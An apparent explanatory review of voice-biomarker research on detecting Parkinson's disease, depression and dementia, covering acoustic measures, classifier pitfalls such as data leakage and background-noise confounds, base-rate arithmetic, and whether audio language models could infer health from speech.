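# Inferring health from the voice: what voice biomarker research shows about audio language models, and which legal categories apply

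## How illness changes speech and how software detects it

A voice biomarker is a measurable feature of speech or other vocal sound, or a score computed from several such features, that serves as a sign of a health condition. Researchers have looked for such signs for decades, with much of the attention on depression, Parkinson's disease and dementia. *Voice as an AI Biomarker of Health* (Bensoussan, Elemento and Rameau, 2024) also lists head and neck cancers and diabetes among the conditions under study. Until recently, the software in this field targeted one disease at a time. A team collected recordings of people with and without the disease and built a classifier to tell them apart. General-purpose AI models now take in speech directly, though nobody built them to find illness. Whether they can find it depends on how illness changes a voice and how much of that change reaches the model.

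Suppose a 68-year-old man asks his phone's voice assistant what time the pharmacy closes. His voice is soft and nearly flat in pitch, and on longer vowels its pitch and loudness waver slowly. He also pauses for a second before "pharmacy". A neurologist might think of Parkinson's disease, since *Parkinson Disease Detection from Speech Articulation Neuromechanics* lists slow fluctuation of pitch and energy among its signs. But vocal tremor can also come from essential tremor, a separate movement disorder, or from dystonia, which causes involuntary muscle contractions. Soft, flat, halting speech also fits low mood, a bad night's sleep, or a phone on the far side of the table.

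### How the body makes speech

*Speech production and acoustic properties*, a textbook chapter from Aalto University, describes how the lungs push air up through the throat to the vocal folds, two bands of tissue that open and close many times a second and chop the airflow into pulses. The rate at which they open and close is the fundamental frequency, which listeners perceive as pitch. It depends on the folds' tension, length and mass, and on the air pressure below them. Above the folds, the throat, mouth and nose form a tube whose shape strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. Phoneticians call the strengthened frequencies formants, and the lowest two largely determine which vowel a listener hears. Speakers make consonants by narrowing or closing the tube, as when the lips shut for a /p/.

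Before any of this, the brain has to choose the words and plan the movements. Illness can interfere at each of these points and leaves different traces depending on where it does. Acoustic cues concern how a person speaks, including pitch, pauses, loudness and voice quality, while linguistic cues concern which words the person uses.

### Parkinson's disease, depression and dementia

Parkinson's disease destroys nerve cells that supply dopamine to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help start movements and set their size. Movements become smaller, including those of the larynx, lips and tongue. Up to 90% of patients eventually develop speech symptoms, according to Wang and Max (2026) in *Disorders of the Basal Ganglia and Cerebellum*. Patients typically speak quietly and in a monotone, with a breathy or rough voice. Their consonants become less precise because the lips or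 tongue don't close fully, so voicing continues into what should be the short silence of a /p/ or /t/. Their vowels become more alike because the tongue and jaw stop short of their targets. People often notice the quietness first. Rodrigo and Duñabeitia (2025), in *Listening to the Mind*, cite evidence that pitch variability in spontaneous speech can fall up to five years before diagnosis.

Levodopa, the standard drug for Parkinson's disease, relieves the limb symptoms well, but Wang and Max found its effect on speech mixed. They also describe a review of 47 studies of deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes near the basal ganglia. Speech improved in 25 studies and worsened in 27, so some studies reported both. Treatment may therefore make a patient walk much better without improving their speech. Many patients can also reach normal loudness when a clinician tells them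 to speak up, and they might do the same when a device keeps misunderstanding them.

Depression affects speech less directly. *Association between acoustic speech features and non-severe levels of anxiety and depression* attributes the changes to muscle tension, which restricts the larynx and the articulators, and to psychomotor retardation, the general slowing of thought and movement that some depressed people show. Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout (2026), in *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health*, reviewed 68 studies, 56 of them on depression. The usual pattern was slower speech, more or longer pauses, lower or flatter pitch, less volume and fewer words. Lee, Kang and Lee (2026), in *The Role of Digital Biomarkers in Physiological Signal-Based Depression Assessment*, found that studies consistently reported slow speech and mostly reported long pauses, but had mixed results on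 pitch.

Even the finding that depressed people pause more needs careful interpretation. In *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, people with major depression paused for an average of 47 seconds in total while telling a negative story, compared with 17 seconds for healthy speakers. The depressed speakers' stories were also far longer, averaging 81 seconds against 31. Based on these averages, silence took up about 58% of the time in the depressed group and 56% in the healthy group, so most of the difference in total pausing came from the length of the stories. The longer stories also run against the usual finding that depressed people say less. Results for pitch can be unexpected too. *Speech Features as Predictors of Momentary Depression Severity* followed depressed patients through sleep deprivation therapy. Faster speech and shorter pauses went with better mood,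 as expected, but so did lower pitch variability, which was the opposite of the expected direction.

Dementia is more apparent in a person's words. People with Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause of dementia, have trouble finding words, rely on pronouns and very common words, repeat and revise themselves, and need more time to convey the same information, according to research summarised in *The Discourse Profile in Corticobasal Syndrome*. They also speak more slowly and hesitate more. Trouble holding a conversation together can come years before other signs, according to *Linguistic Markers in Spontaneous Speech*. Researchers disagree about how grammar changes, as *Dependency Grammar Approach to the Syntactic Complexity in the Discourse* describes. Many find that patients use shorter and simpler sentences, but there is also evidence that they keep the basic rules of sentence structure.

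The linguistic signs also depend on the language. *Connected Speech Characteristics of Bengali Speakers With Alzheimer's Disease* found that patients spoke about 60 words a minute, compared with 136 for healthy speakers, which agrees with results elsewhere. But pronouns made up 5% of the patients' words and 10% of the healthy speakers' words, the reverse of the usual pattern. The study had only six patients, so the figures are rough, but a detector that treated frequent pronouns as a warning sign would have been more likely to flag the healthy speakers than the patients.

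### Jitter and shimmer

Two acoustic measures recur throughout this research. The vocal folds never repeat a cycle exactly. Jitter is the variation in the length of successive cycles, and shimmer is the variation in their strength. Listeners perceive a lot of either as roughness, breathiness or hoarseness. In the common relative version, given in Aalto University's *Jitter and shimmer*, jitter is the average difference between neighbouring cycle lengths divided by the average cycle length:

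$$\text{jitter} = \frac{|T_2 - T_1| + |T_3 - T_2| + \dots + |T_N - T_{N-1}|}{(N-1)\,\bar{T}}$$

Here $T_i$ is the length of cycle $i$, $N$ is the number of cycles and $\bar{T}$ is their average length. Shimmer has the same form, with the peak amplitude $A_i$ of each cycle in place of its length:

$$\text{shimmer} = \frac{|A_2 - A_1| + |A_3 - A_2| + \dots + |A_N - A_{N-1}|}{(N-1)\,\bar{A}}$$

If five cycles last 8.0, 8.1, 8.0, 7.9 and 8.0 milliseconds, the pitch is about 125 cycles a second. Each neighbouring pair differs by 0.1 ms and the average length is 8.0 ms, so jitter is 0.1 / 8.0 = 1.25%. If the amplitudes are 1.00, 0.96, 1.02, 0.98 and 1.04, the differences average 0.05 and the amplitudes average 1.00, so shimmer is 5%. Both values would count as suspicious by the thresholds cited in the manual for Praat, a widely used speech analysis program. *Voice 2. Jitter* cites a threshold for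 pathology of 1.040% from a rival program, and *Voice 3. Shimmer* (2003) cites 3.810%.

The jitter threshold comes with a warning that it is probably too high because noise affected the measurements behind it. If a perfectly steady voice has five cycles of 8.0 ms and background noise makes the software misplace one boundary between cycles by 0.1 ms, the measured lengths become 8.0, 8.1, 7.9, 8.0 and 8.0 ms. Jitter again comes out at 1.25%, although the voice has none. Real measurements average over hundreds of cycles, which reduces the effect of a single error, but a noisy room causes many errors. For this reason phoneticians usually take these measures from long sustained vowels, which people don't produce when they ask about a pharmacy.

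### One sign, many causes

None of the signs above is specific to one disease. *Detecting Bulbar Involvement in Patients with Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* uses jitter and shimmer for a different neurological illness, and *Spectral, cepstral, and short-term acoustic measures in women* found that both measures were higher in women with ordinary disorders of the larynx. Smoking and alcohol can also raise them. Colds can affect the voice too, so *Acoustic Changes in Voicemail Transmission Induced by Mobile Phones*, which compared a phone with a studio microphone, excluded volunteers with respiratory infections, reflux, asthma or allergies.

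Cummins, White and colleagues (2025), in *Collection and Analysis of Repeated Speech Samples*, add fatigue, hydration, emotion, the menstrual cycle, age and medication, and warn that such influences can "mask or even mimic" the effect of a change in health. Medication is a problem because patients take it and healthy volunteers mostly don't, so a classifier could separate the two groups by a side effect. Accent and native language shift pitch, rhythm and vowels for reasons unrelated to health.

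A healthy voice also varies from day to day and within a single day. Cummins and colleagues describe an experiment in which 40 healthy young adults repeated the same speaking tasks two or three days apart in the same room. Only half of the 56 speech features showed moderate agreement between the two recordings. In another experiment they describe, 45 healthy women recorded themselves three times a day, and their voice measurements were worse in the morning.

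Recording equipment and rooms also add differences, and a classifier will exploit them if they line up with the diagnosis. *Vocal biomarker predicts fatigue in people with COVID-19* had to split its recordings by type of phone, because the algorithm otherwise separated iPhone from Android recordings instead of detecting fatigue. *Acoustic Features of Sustained Phonation for Schizophrenia Classification* included no healthy volunteers recorded in the room where patients were tested, and several checks could not rule out that room acoustics may have helped the classifier.

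### Two generations of detector

The older way to build a detector starts with features that researchers choose by hand. For example, Kabir and Munira (2026), in *Zero-Shot Parkinson's Disease Detection from Speech*, cut each recording into ten-second pieces and computed 71 numbers for each piece, including jitter, shimmer and mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which summarise the overall shape of the sound spectrum in a short slice of time. A conventional detector passes such numbers to a classifier, a fairly simple statistical model that learns from labelled recordings how to weigh them. Combining features can help when each one alone fails. Uy and colleagues describe a small fatigue experiment in which several interpretable features showed no significant difference individually, but a model that pooled many features classified the speakers well.

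In the newer method, a neural network learns the features. It first trains on a very large amount of general speech without health labels, on a task such as filling in masked stretches of sound or transcribing words. It then turns each new recording into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that summarises the sound. Researchers train a small classifier on the embeddings of patients and healthy speakers. They no longer have to guess in advance which property of the voice matters, but they usually cannot say what any one number in the embedding represents. The numbers may reflect something other than illness. Uy and colleagues cite a study of depression in which most of the variation in the embeddings reflected the speakers' sex and identity.

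Detectors of both generations learned what an illness sounds like from recordings of people with a known diagnosis, but a general-purpose model is not trained this way.

### How an audio language model works

An audio language model is a general-purpose language model that takes sound as input through an audio encoder. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HearSay Benchmark*, give the standard design, and the pharmacy question can serve as the example. Five seconds of sound at 16,000 samples a second is a waveform of 80,000 numbers. The software slides a short window along the waveform and computes the acoustic features of each slice. With $T$ samples, a window of $N_w$ samples and a step of $N_h$ samples, the number of slices is

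$$L_a = \left\lfloor \frac{T - N_w}{N_h} \right\rfloor + 1$$

With the common settings of a 400-sample window (25 ms) and a 160-sample step (10 ms), the question becomes 498 slices. The encoder, a neural network, turns the slices into vectors, and a projection gives these vectors the same length as the ones the language model uses for pieces of text. The software joins the audio vectors and the vectors of any written instruction into one sequence. The language model then predicts the next word of an answer from the whole sequence and the words so far, as it does with text. In Qwen2-Audio, one of the models that Kabir and Munira tested, the encoder comes from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, and the language model comes from Alibaba's Qwen family.

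Each of these steps could lose a sign of illness. A 25 ms window covers about three cycles of a voice at 125 cycles a second, so a difference of 0.1 ms between neighbouring cycles can reach the encoder only as a slight blurring of the spectrum. Pauses, speaking rate and the rise and fall of pitch extend over dozens of slices and should be much easier to preserve. Training an encoder to transcribe also does little to preserve information that doesn't help identify words, though some of it may remain.

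In many voice assistants, a speech recogniser has instead transcribed the words and passed only the text to the language model. The model would receive the question about opening hours from the man in the example, but not the tremor, the softness or the pause before "pharmacy". A transcript can still contain linguistic cues, so a long conversation with someone who has Alzheimer's disease could show vague nouns and repeated sentences, provided the recogniser doesn't remove them.

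Wang and colleagues tested how well models infer personal attributes such as age, income and accent from audio and from transcripts of the same clips. The best model beat random guessing on most attributes when given the audio, but accuracy with transcripts fell below random guessing, probably because a refusal or an "I can't tell" counts as a wrong answer. The clips were mostly excerpts from public lectures, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much a transcript of someone's private conversations would reveal.

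### How to read the scores

Sensitivity is the share of affected people whom a detector flags, and specificity is the share of unaffected people whom it does not flag. Both are needed to judge a detector. Kabir and Munira gave recordings of 60 Bengali speakers with Parkinson's disease and 60 without it to a model called Audio-Reasoner. It flagged 55 of the 60 patients, a sensitivity of 91.67%, but also 54 of the 60 healthy speakers, a specificity of 10%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two, was 50.83%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

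Most detectors produce a score before they produce a yes or no. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random affected person gets a higher score than a random unaffected one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on where the detector draws the line between yes and no. Kabir and Munira also gave the text model LLaMA 3 a written list of acoustic measurements from Italian speakers, 28 with Parkinson's disease and 22 without. The model flagged one patient and no healthy speakers, for a balanced accuracy of 51.79%. Yet its AUC was 0.805, so the patient had the higher score in about four of every five pairs of a patient and a healthy speaker. A developer with some labelled recordings could have moved the line and got a usable detector, but a member of the public who asks the model sees only the answer, which was "healthy" for all but one speaker.

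None of these measures shows how often a flag is correct, which depends on how common the illness is. If a detector with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity ran on 10,000 users, 100 of them ill, it would flag 80 ill users and 1,980 healthy ones, so fewer than 4 in 100 flags would be correct. Clinical studies often recruit about as many patients as healthy volunteers, and in such a group about 80 in 100 of the same detector's flags would be correct.

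Both of Kabir and Munira's results came from zero-shot prompting, in which a model gets instructions for a task but no training examples of it. They prompted the audio models to weigh cues including pitch variability, consonant precision and breathiness, and to answer 0 for healthy or 1 for Parkinson's disease. A zero-shot test therefore still involves a person who suspects a particular disease and knows roughly what it sounds like.

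### Four conditions for carrying the research over

The clinical research would apply to general-purpose audio models only if four things are true:

1. The signal exists. People with the illness speak differently, on average, from comparable people without it, and the difference does not come from age, medication, rooms or microphones.
2. The signal survives a change of population. It has to hold for people in other places, speaking other languages into other devices, and for ordinary talk as well as test tasks. In the studies that Uy and colleagues reviewed, 54 of 68 used controlled tasks such as reading a set text or holding a vowel, and only 3 captured speech passively in daily life.
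3. The general model retains the signal and can report it. The encoder has to pass the relevant differences on, and the language model has to be able to connect them with an illness and put that into words when someone asks.
4. The model's output or behaviour uses the signal. The man asks about the pharmacy and the answer changes because of how he sounded: the model mentions a doctor, say, or simplifies its wording, or writes a note about his health into a stored profile.

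The fourth condition requires the signal to be present inside the model, but the model need not be able to name the illness. A model might give shorter and gentler answers to people with flat, slow voices and still do no better than chance when a researcher asks it which speakers are depressed.

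## Studies that compare patients with healthy speakers

Most of the evidence that illness changes the voice in a detectable way comes from studies that record people with a diagnosis and healthy volunteers, train a classifier on most of the recordings, and test it on the rest. In five-fold cross-validation, a common version, researchers divide the recordings into five parts and train five times, holding back a different part for testing each time. The test recordings are new to the classifier, but they come from the same collection, usually with the same clinic, equipment and recruitment method. A good score shows that something in the recordings separates the two groups, but it doesn't show that the illness is responsible, that the difference would appear elsewhere, or that the classifier could tell this illness from a similar one.

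### Parkinson's disease

*Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) reviewed 264 studies that used machine learning to detect the disease from nine kinds of biomarker, including brain scans, gait, handwriting, blood and voice. Among the 252 studies that reported accuracy, the median was 95.3%. According to figures cited in the review, specialists diagnose Parkinson's correctly only about 80–84% of the time. The classifiers learned from clinical diagnoses, so the typical study reports that its classifier matched clinicians' diagnoses more often than such diagnoses are correct.

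The reviewers rated each study with PROBAST, a standard checklist for bias in prediction models, and put 259 studies (98.1%) at high risk of bias and none at low risk. A study rates worse if its classifier was not tested on people from a different source, and only 20 studies (7.6%) had such a test. When the reviewers left that item out, 215 studies (81.4%) were still at high risk, most often because the sample was too small for the model. The reviewers chose the most-cited papers on each kind of biomarker, so the percentages may not hold for less-cited work.

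Forty-four of the studies analysed voice. Their median accuracy was 95.0%, and four reported 100%. The median AUC was 0.97 among the 15 that reported one. Pinto Neto and Pinho rated 43 of the 44 at high risk of bias, and only five tested a classifier across separate groups of speakers. Seventeen used the small public voice collections in a repository at the University of California, Irvine. Papers that reuse the same few speakers can look like replications, but they are closer to several analyses of one experiment.

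Median accuracy ranged only from 91.2% to 97.1% across the nine kinds of biomarker. Pinto Neto and Pinho think it unlikely that voice recordings, brain scans and blood tests all detect Parkinson's almost perfectly, and more likely that the same flaws inflate all the results. Also, 251 of the 264 studies concerned people who already had a diagnosis, whereas the man asking about the pharmacy, if he has Parkinson's, has not been diagnosed.

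### Depression

Reported scores for depression are lower. *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression* (Maran, Braquehais and colleagues, 2025) pooled 105 studies. Many of these tried several models or sets of features, so the paper pooled each study's best and worst results separately. The best accuracies averaged 81%, with 84% sensitivity and 83% specificity. The worst averaged 66%, with 63% sensitivity and 60% specificity. Someone who builds a single detector without knowing in advance which version will do best should expect a result between these averages.

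Accuracy can also overstate a detector's performance when the groups differ in size. If 70 of 100 speakers are healthy, a classifier that calls everyone healthy is 70% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is 50%. In *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) pooled studies that detected depression from spoken or written words. Accuracy was 0.80 across 43 studies, and balanced accuracy was 0.71 across 16. The two figures come from different sets of studies, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to how much accuracy overstates performance.

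Reviewers who look for the acoustic differences behind such scores find less than the scores suggest. *The Role of Voice Acoustics in Depression Assessment* (Cantor-Cutiva, Carrillo-González and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies and rated eight weak, eight moderate and one strong. The review could pool only one measure, average pitch, from six studies. Average pitch was 1.82 Hz lower in the depressed groups, which is less than 1% of a voice at 200 Hz and well within chance (p = 0.56). However, one of the six studies compared people who had rheumatoid arthritis with healthy volunteers, and two recruited no separate control group, so the pooled figure is weak evidence either way. It also concerns average pitch, whereas clinicians more often describe a flat pitch.

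Uy and colleagues found that qualities a listener could notice, such as pauses (27 studies) and speech rate (19 studies), mostly changed in the same direction across studies. Jitter and shimmer often rose, but the results varied from study to study. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which 37 studies used to summarize spectral shape, showed no consistent direction.

Even a dependable difference between groups can be a poor test for individuals. In *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, the first MFCC averaged 101.9 when depressed people told a positive story and 90.5 when healthy people did. The difference remained significant after adjustment for age, education and sex (p = 0.001). The standard deviations were 12.4 and 13.7. If both groups follow a bell curve, the AUC for this feature alone is

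$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2}}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{11.4}{18.5}\right) \approx 0.73$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the mean and standard deviation for the depressed group, $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are those for the healthy group, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Some differences may also follow from others. Depressed speakers used a less varied vocabulary in the negative story, with 0.65 distinct words per word spoken against 0.75. But people repeat words more the longer they talk, and the depressed speakers' stories were much longer.

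Studies also use different criteria for who counts as depressed. Of the 17 studies that Cantor-Cutiva and colleagues examined, 11 used the Hamilton scale, which a clinician scores after an interview. In the studies that Maran and colleagues pooled, the most common measure was the Patient Health Questionnaire, which people fill in themselves. A classifier trained on questionnaire scores learns to predict those scores, which don't always match a psychiatrist's diagnosis.

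Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, included only studies with at least one assessment made by a clinician, at least 50 participants and a test on speakers absent from the training data. Thirty-four studies qualified, with 37 evaluations and a median of 118 participants. Of these evaluations, 32% included a test on an independent dataset, compared with 2 of the 68 studies that Uy and colleagues selected under looser criteria. Only 8% of evaluations took place in a working clinic or the community. No evaluation met all five criteria for clinical readiness: adequate sample size, external validation, prospective data collection, real-world testing and an explainable model.

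### The WhatsApp study

Otani, Aguiar and colleagues (2026), in *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages*, cut each recording into 50 ms slices and computed 68 acoustic features for each slice. They trained seven ordinary classifiers on these features, including logistic regression, a random forest and a small neural network. None of the classifiers was a language model or used the speakers' words. However, a January 2026 press release from the publisher PLOS described the system as a "medical large language model" that detected depression in women from WhatsApp voice notes with over 91% accuracy. Byford (2026), in *AI may be able to detect depression from your Whatsapp voice notes*, reproduced the release.

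The researchers trained the classifiers on voice notes from 86 Brazilians and tested them on 74 others, whom a different team had diagnosed at a separate institution. Each test participant counted from one to ten in one message and described the past week in another. The best classifier correctly classified 33 of the 36 recordings of women describing their week (91.67%), including 14 of the 15 from depressed women and 19 of the 21 from healthy women. For men, it correctly classified 27 of 36 (75%). The 78% that the press release gives for men is an AUC of 0.783 from the counting task, on which the best accuracy for men was 80%.

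In some respects this design is better than most. The test speakers were new, everyone recorded on their own phone, and patients and healthy volunteers followed the same instructions. The training recordings were less well matched, because the patients' notes were messages to their doctors' offices while they were ill, and the volunteers picked ordinary messages of their own. A classifier could have learned to recognize messages to a doctor, but that would not have helped it on the test.

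The study tested few speakers, however, and the confidence intervals are wide. For the best classifier on the women's descriptions of their week, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC ran from 0.82 to 1.00. For the best classifier on the men's descriptions, it ran from 0.58 to 0.91. The 91.67% accuracy is the highest of seven results, which ranged from 83% upwards. The published graphs place each classifier's cut-off where it best separates the two groups of test speakers. If the accuracy figures use those cut-offs, they would be inflated, because the cut-offs were fitted to the test speakers.

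Otani and colleagues also removed silences from the recordings before analysis, so their classifiers had little access to pauses, one of the more consistent signs of depression. The classifiers relied mostly on the shape of the sound spectrum instead. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a general-purpose model could detect depression in a voice note without training on labelled examples.

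### Dementia, and recordings of silence

*Evaluating spoken language as a biomarker for automated screening of cognitive impairment* describes a random forest trained on linguistic features of speech from 291 people in DementiaBank, a large shared collection. Its sensitivity was 69.4% and its specificity 83.3%, but specificity fell to 52.5% in a pilot with 22 people outside the collection. These scores are modest but have a plausible basis, since patients with dementia use words differently from healthy speakers.

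Some much higher scores on DementiaBank recordings depended on something other than speech. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, studied DementiaBank's Pitt corpus, in which people describe a picture to an interviewer. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language.) They removed all speech, joined the remaining silences and trained a classifier on them. They repeated the tests after reducing steady background noise and evening out the volume, and ran the same comparison on a Mandarin collection.

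| Recordings | Accuracy, full recording | Accuracy, silence only |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt corpus, original | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Pitt corpus, processed | 82.0% | 63.1% |
| Mandarin, original | 81.0% | 57.3% |
| Mandarin, processed | 80.7% | 58.8% |

In the original Pitt recordings, a classifier could identify patients almost perfectly from the silences alone, most likely because the background noise differed between the two groups. A classifier trained only on the participants' speech could also identify the patients from the interviewer's voice, with 83.1% accuracy. Results on the processed recordings and the Mandarin ones suggest that the real signal in this task supports about 80% accuracy. An audio language model that has never trained on such a collection can't exploit its background noise, so 80% is the fairer figure to compare it with.

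Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, looked for the same problem in five other collections. They scored classifiers with weighted F1, which combines how many people in each group a classifier finds with how often its labels are right. A perfect score is 1. In a Spanish Parkinson's collection, classifiers scored 0.71 on silence alone and 0.72 on the full recordings. After noise reduction, the scores fell to 0.54 on silence and 0.68 on the full recordings, so the classifiers probably relied partly on background noise there too.

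Their result for depression is harder to interpret. On one set of features, the classifier scored 0.67 with silence and 0.66 with full recordings. It is more likely that it found almost nothing in either version than that it used the room, as other classifiers did. Only 66 of the 275 people in that collection counted as depressed, and a classifier that labelled everyone healthy would score about 0.66. Some of the other collections were tiny. One had 15 speakers, so a fifth held back for testing is three people, and a score from so few can swing widely. The clearest result came from a collection of people who stutter, in which the classifier had to identify the recording site and scored up to 0.89.

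### Leakage, age, easy cases and small samples

Data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the training process, can inflate scores as much as background noise can. Researchers often cut one interview into dozens of clips, and if they shuffle the clips before splitting them, the same person can end up in both the training and the test set. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed*, measured the effect on 6,545 clips of interviews with 189 people. They tested two classifiers on half of the clips from each of 38 people. One classifier trained on 5,117 clips from the other 151 people. The second trained on the same number of clips, but 714 of them were the other half of the test speakers' clips.

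The first classifier labelled 58.74% of the test clips correctly and the second 97.65%. The second kind of training also produced a model that could tell which of the 38 people was speaking 91% of the time, compared with under 3% for guessing. Such a model only has to remember which label belongs to which voice. Of the 189 people, 133 were not depressed, so answering "not depressed" every time would be right for about 70% of them. The best of the other models that Yeh and colleagues tested on unfamiliar speakers reached only 70.31%. It is hard to know how many published scores are flawed because the model could recognise the speakers. Of the 264 Parkinson's studies, 46 reported the number of recordings, images or signals without a usable number of people.

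Age can also separate the groups, because voices change with age. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2025) recruited 110 older Koreans for *Decoding Dementia from Speech*. Those with mild cognitive impairment due to Alzheimer's disease averaged 77.8 years and the healthy volunteers 72.5. A classifier that had learned only to estimate age from the voice would tell these two groups apart better than chance. In the WhatsApp study's test group, the depressed men averaged 39 years and the healthy men 32, although that difference could be due to chance.

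Most studies also make the task easier by leaving out the people who are hardest to classify. Otani and colleagues excluded current smokers and anyone with dementia, chronic respiratory disease or a recent cold, and their healthy volunteers had no mental disorders. *Early Detection of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias From Spontaneous Speech* included 703 healthy people and 405 with Alzheimer's disease, but only 81 with mild cognitive impairment. Outside a study, people have colds, sleep badly and have mild or early symptoms, and a classifier that separates clear-cut cases could fail on many of them.

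Small samples make all of this worse, because researchers tend to report the best of several attempts. If seven classifiers guess at random on 36 recordings, each will be right half the time on average, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. The best of the seven will typically score about 61% if their guesses are independent. Pinto Neto and Pinho found that accuracy was slightly lower in studies with larger samples (a rank correlation of −0.22). The trend was stronger among studies that relied on cross-validation (−0.38) and absent among those with a single held-out test set. This fits the idea that chance and selection raise scores in small studies, though the correlation is weak and the studies differ in many other ways.

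### From a study group to 1,000 people

Study groups also contain a far larger share of ill people than the public does, with an average of 45.9% depressed in the studies that Maran and colleagues pooled. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people are depressed and that a test has 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity, which lies between the pooled best and worst results. The test flags 70 of the depressed people and misses 30. It also flags 30% of the 900 others, which is 270 people. Of the 340 people it flags, about 21% are depressed. In general, with sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and a share $p$ of people who have the illness, the share of flags that are correct is

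$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

If 45.9% of people were depressed, as in the average study, about 66% of the same test's flags would be correct, although its accuracy would still be 70%. Among the 1,000 people, a test that matched the best pooled results, with 84% sensitivity and 83% specificity, would flag 84 who are depressed and 153 who are not, so 35% of its flags would be correct. A test with 70% sensitivity would need about 92% specificity for half its flags to be correct in this group. These figures also assume that the test works as well on ordinary people as it did on study volunteers.

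A flag still raises the chance that a person is depressed from 10% to 21%, which could be useful to a doctor who follows up each flag with an interview. If a voice assistant wrote "possible depression" into each flagged user's profile without that interview, the label would be correct for 70 people and wrong for 270.

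## Tests on new populations and other questionnaires

External validation checks whether a classifier works as well on people from a different source as it did on the volunteers in its study. Researchers run the finished classifier on the new group without changing it. Several such tests for depression appeared in 2026, and most scores fell sharply.

### Two German clinics

In an earlier study at a hospital in Aachen, a classifier using ten speech features separated depressed patients from healthy volunteers with an AUC of 0.93. For *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, the same group trained new classifiers on the 96 people from Aachen and tested them on 39 people in Oldenburg, 20 of them depressed. People at both sites sat in a quiet room and spoke into a tablet about one good and one bad event in their lives. The AUC in Oldenburg was 0.63. The classifier flagged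 19 of the 20 patients, but also 13 of the 19 healthy volunteers.

A classifier using only age, sex and years of education reached 0.67. When the researchers removed the part of each speech feature that age and education could predict, the speech classifier fell to 0.59. The Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire that patients fill in themselves, reached 0.82. With only 39 people, the ranking is uncertain (the 95% interval for speech ran from 0.52 to 0.75). The Oldenburg group was also a hard test, because its members were more than ten years older on average and its patients had milder symptoms.

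In the same study, the gap between depressed and healthy speakers in story length and total pausing did not vary significantly between the two clinics, but the gap in jitter and shimmer did. During the negative story, shimmer in Aachen averaged 12.7% for healthy volunteers and 14.7% for patients. In Oldenburg it averaged 16.9% for healthy volunteers and 14.7% for patients, so a rule learned in Aachen that higher shimmer indicates depression would have failed there. The researchers attribute this to recording conditions, including a switch from an Apple to a Samsung tablet. But a different tablet should shift both groups, and the patients' average was the same at both clinics, so differences between the volunteers probably contributed too.

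The paper lists MFCCs among its most robust markers, but the difference between patients and healthy people in the first MFCC also changed direction between sites. In the positive story, the average was 85.2 for healthy people and 101.8 for patients in Aachen, but 104.9 for healthy people and 102.1 for patients in Oldenburg. The pooled difference behind the AUC of 0.73 calculated earlier therefore came entirely from Aachen.

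### Pregnant participants

Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument*, tested transfer in both directions in a larger group. They recruited 390 people across the United States, at about 22 weeks of pregnancy, through an online survey panel. Each person made four recordings in a web browser: a short sound check, a minute about the pregnancy, a minute on another topic and a two-minute reading passage. They also filled in two depression questionnaires, the eight-question Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-8) and a modified nine-question version of the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale. After exclusions, such as duplicate sessions and missing recordings, the main analysis included 316 people.

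The team took unusual care to prevent data leakage. They selected features and fitted classifiers on the training folds only, and kept one session per person. They also reran the analysis with shuffled labels, and separately with random numbers in place of the features. A sound procedure should score about 0.5 in both tests, and theirs scored 0.508 and 0.504.

Before the analysis, the researchers publicly registered their main test, which was to predict a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more from the reading passage. The model combined 375 acoustic features with a numerical summary of social and health conditions in each person's zip code. Its AUC was 0.494 (95% interval 0.431 to 0.560). The acoustic features alone had an AUC of 0.452. They then ran all 16 combinations of four speaking tasks and four definitions of a positive result. The best AUC was 0.569, and none of the 16 results was significant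 after correction for the number of tests.

They next applied the acoustic model to two collections of clinical interviews with American adults, DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC, where it scored 0.505 and 0.478. These failures show little about transfer, because the model had learned nothing from the pregnant participants that could transfer. E-DAIC is also an extended version of DAIC-WOZ, so the two evaluations are nearly the same test. The 20 features that the model relied on did carry information about the source of a recording, separating the pregnancy recordings from the interviews with an AUC of 0.88 to 0.89.

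Testing in the other direction was more informative. Kintsugi, a voice-screening company that has since closed, had released its depression model publicly. Abramenko, Stein and Vaz, who built the model there, describe the work in *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* (2026). They collected speech from 34,457 people and trained the model on 23,743 of them. Each person spoke for about a minute on their own phone, tablet or laptop about a topic such as a favourite holiday or sport. They also answered an anxiety questionnaire and the PHQ-9, which adds a question on self-harm to the PHQ-8. On 5,353 other people from the same collection, the model's AUC for depression was 0.788.

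Wiley and colleagues ran this model without any adjustment:

| Model | Pregnant participants, PHQ-8 | Pregnant participants, modified Edinburgh scale | DAIC-WOZ | E-DAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on pregnant participants (acoustic features only) | 0.452 | 0.474 | 0.505 | 0.478 |
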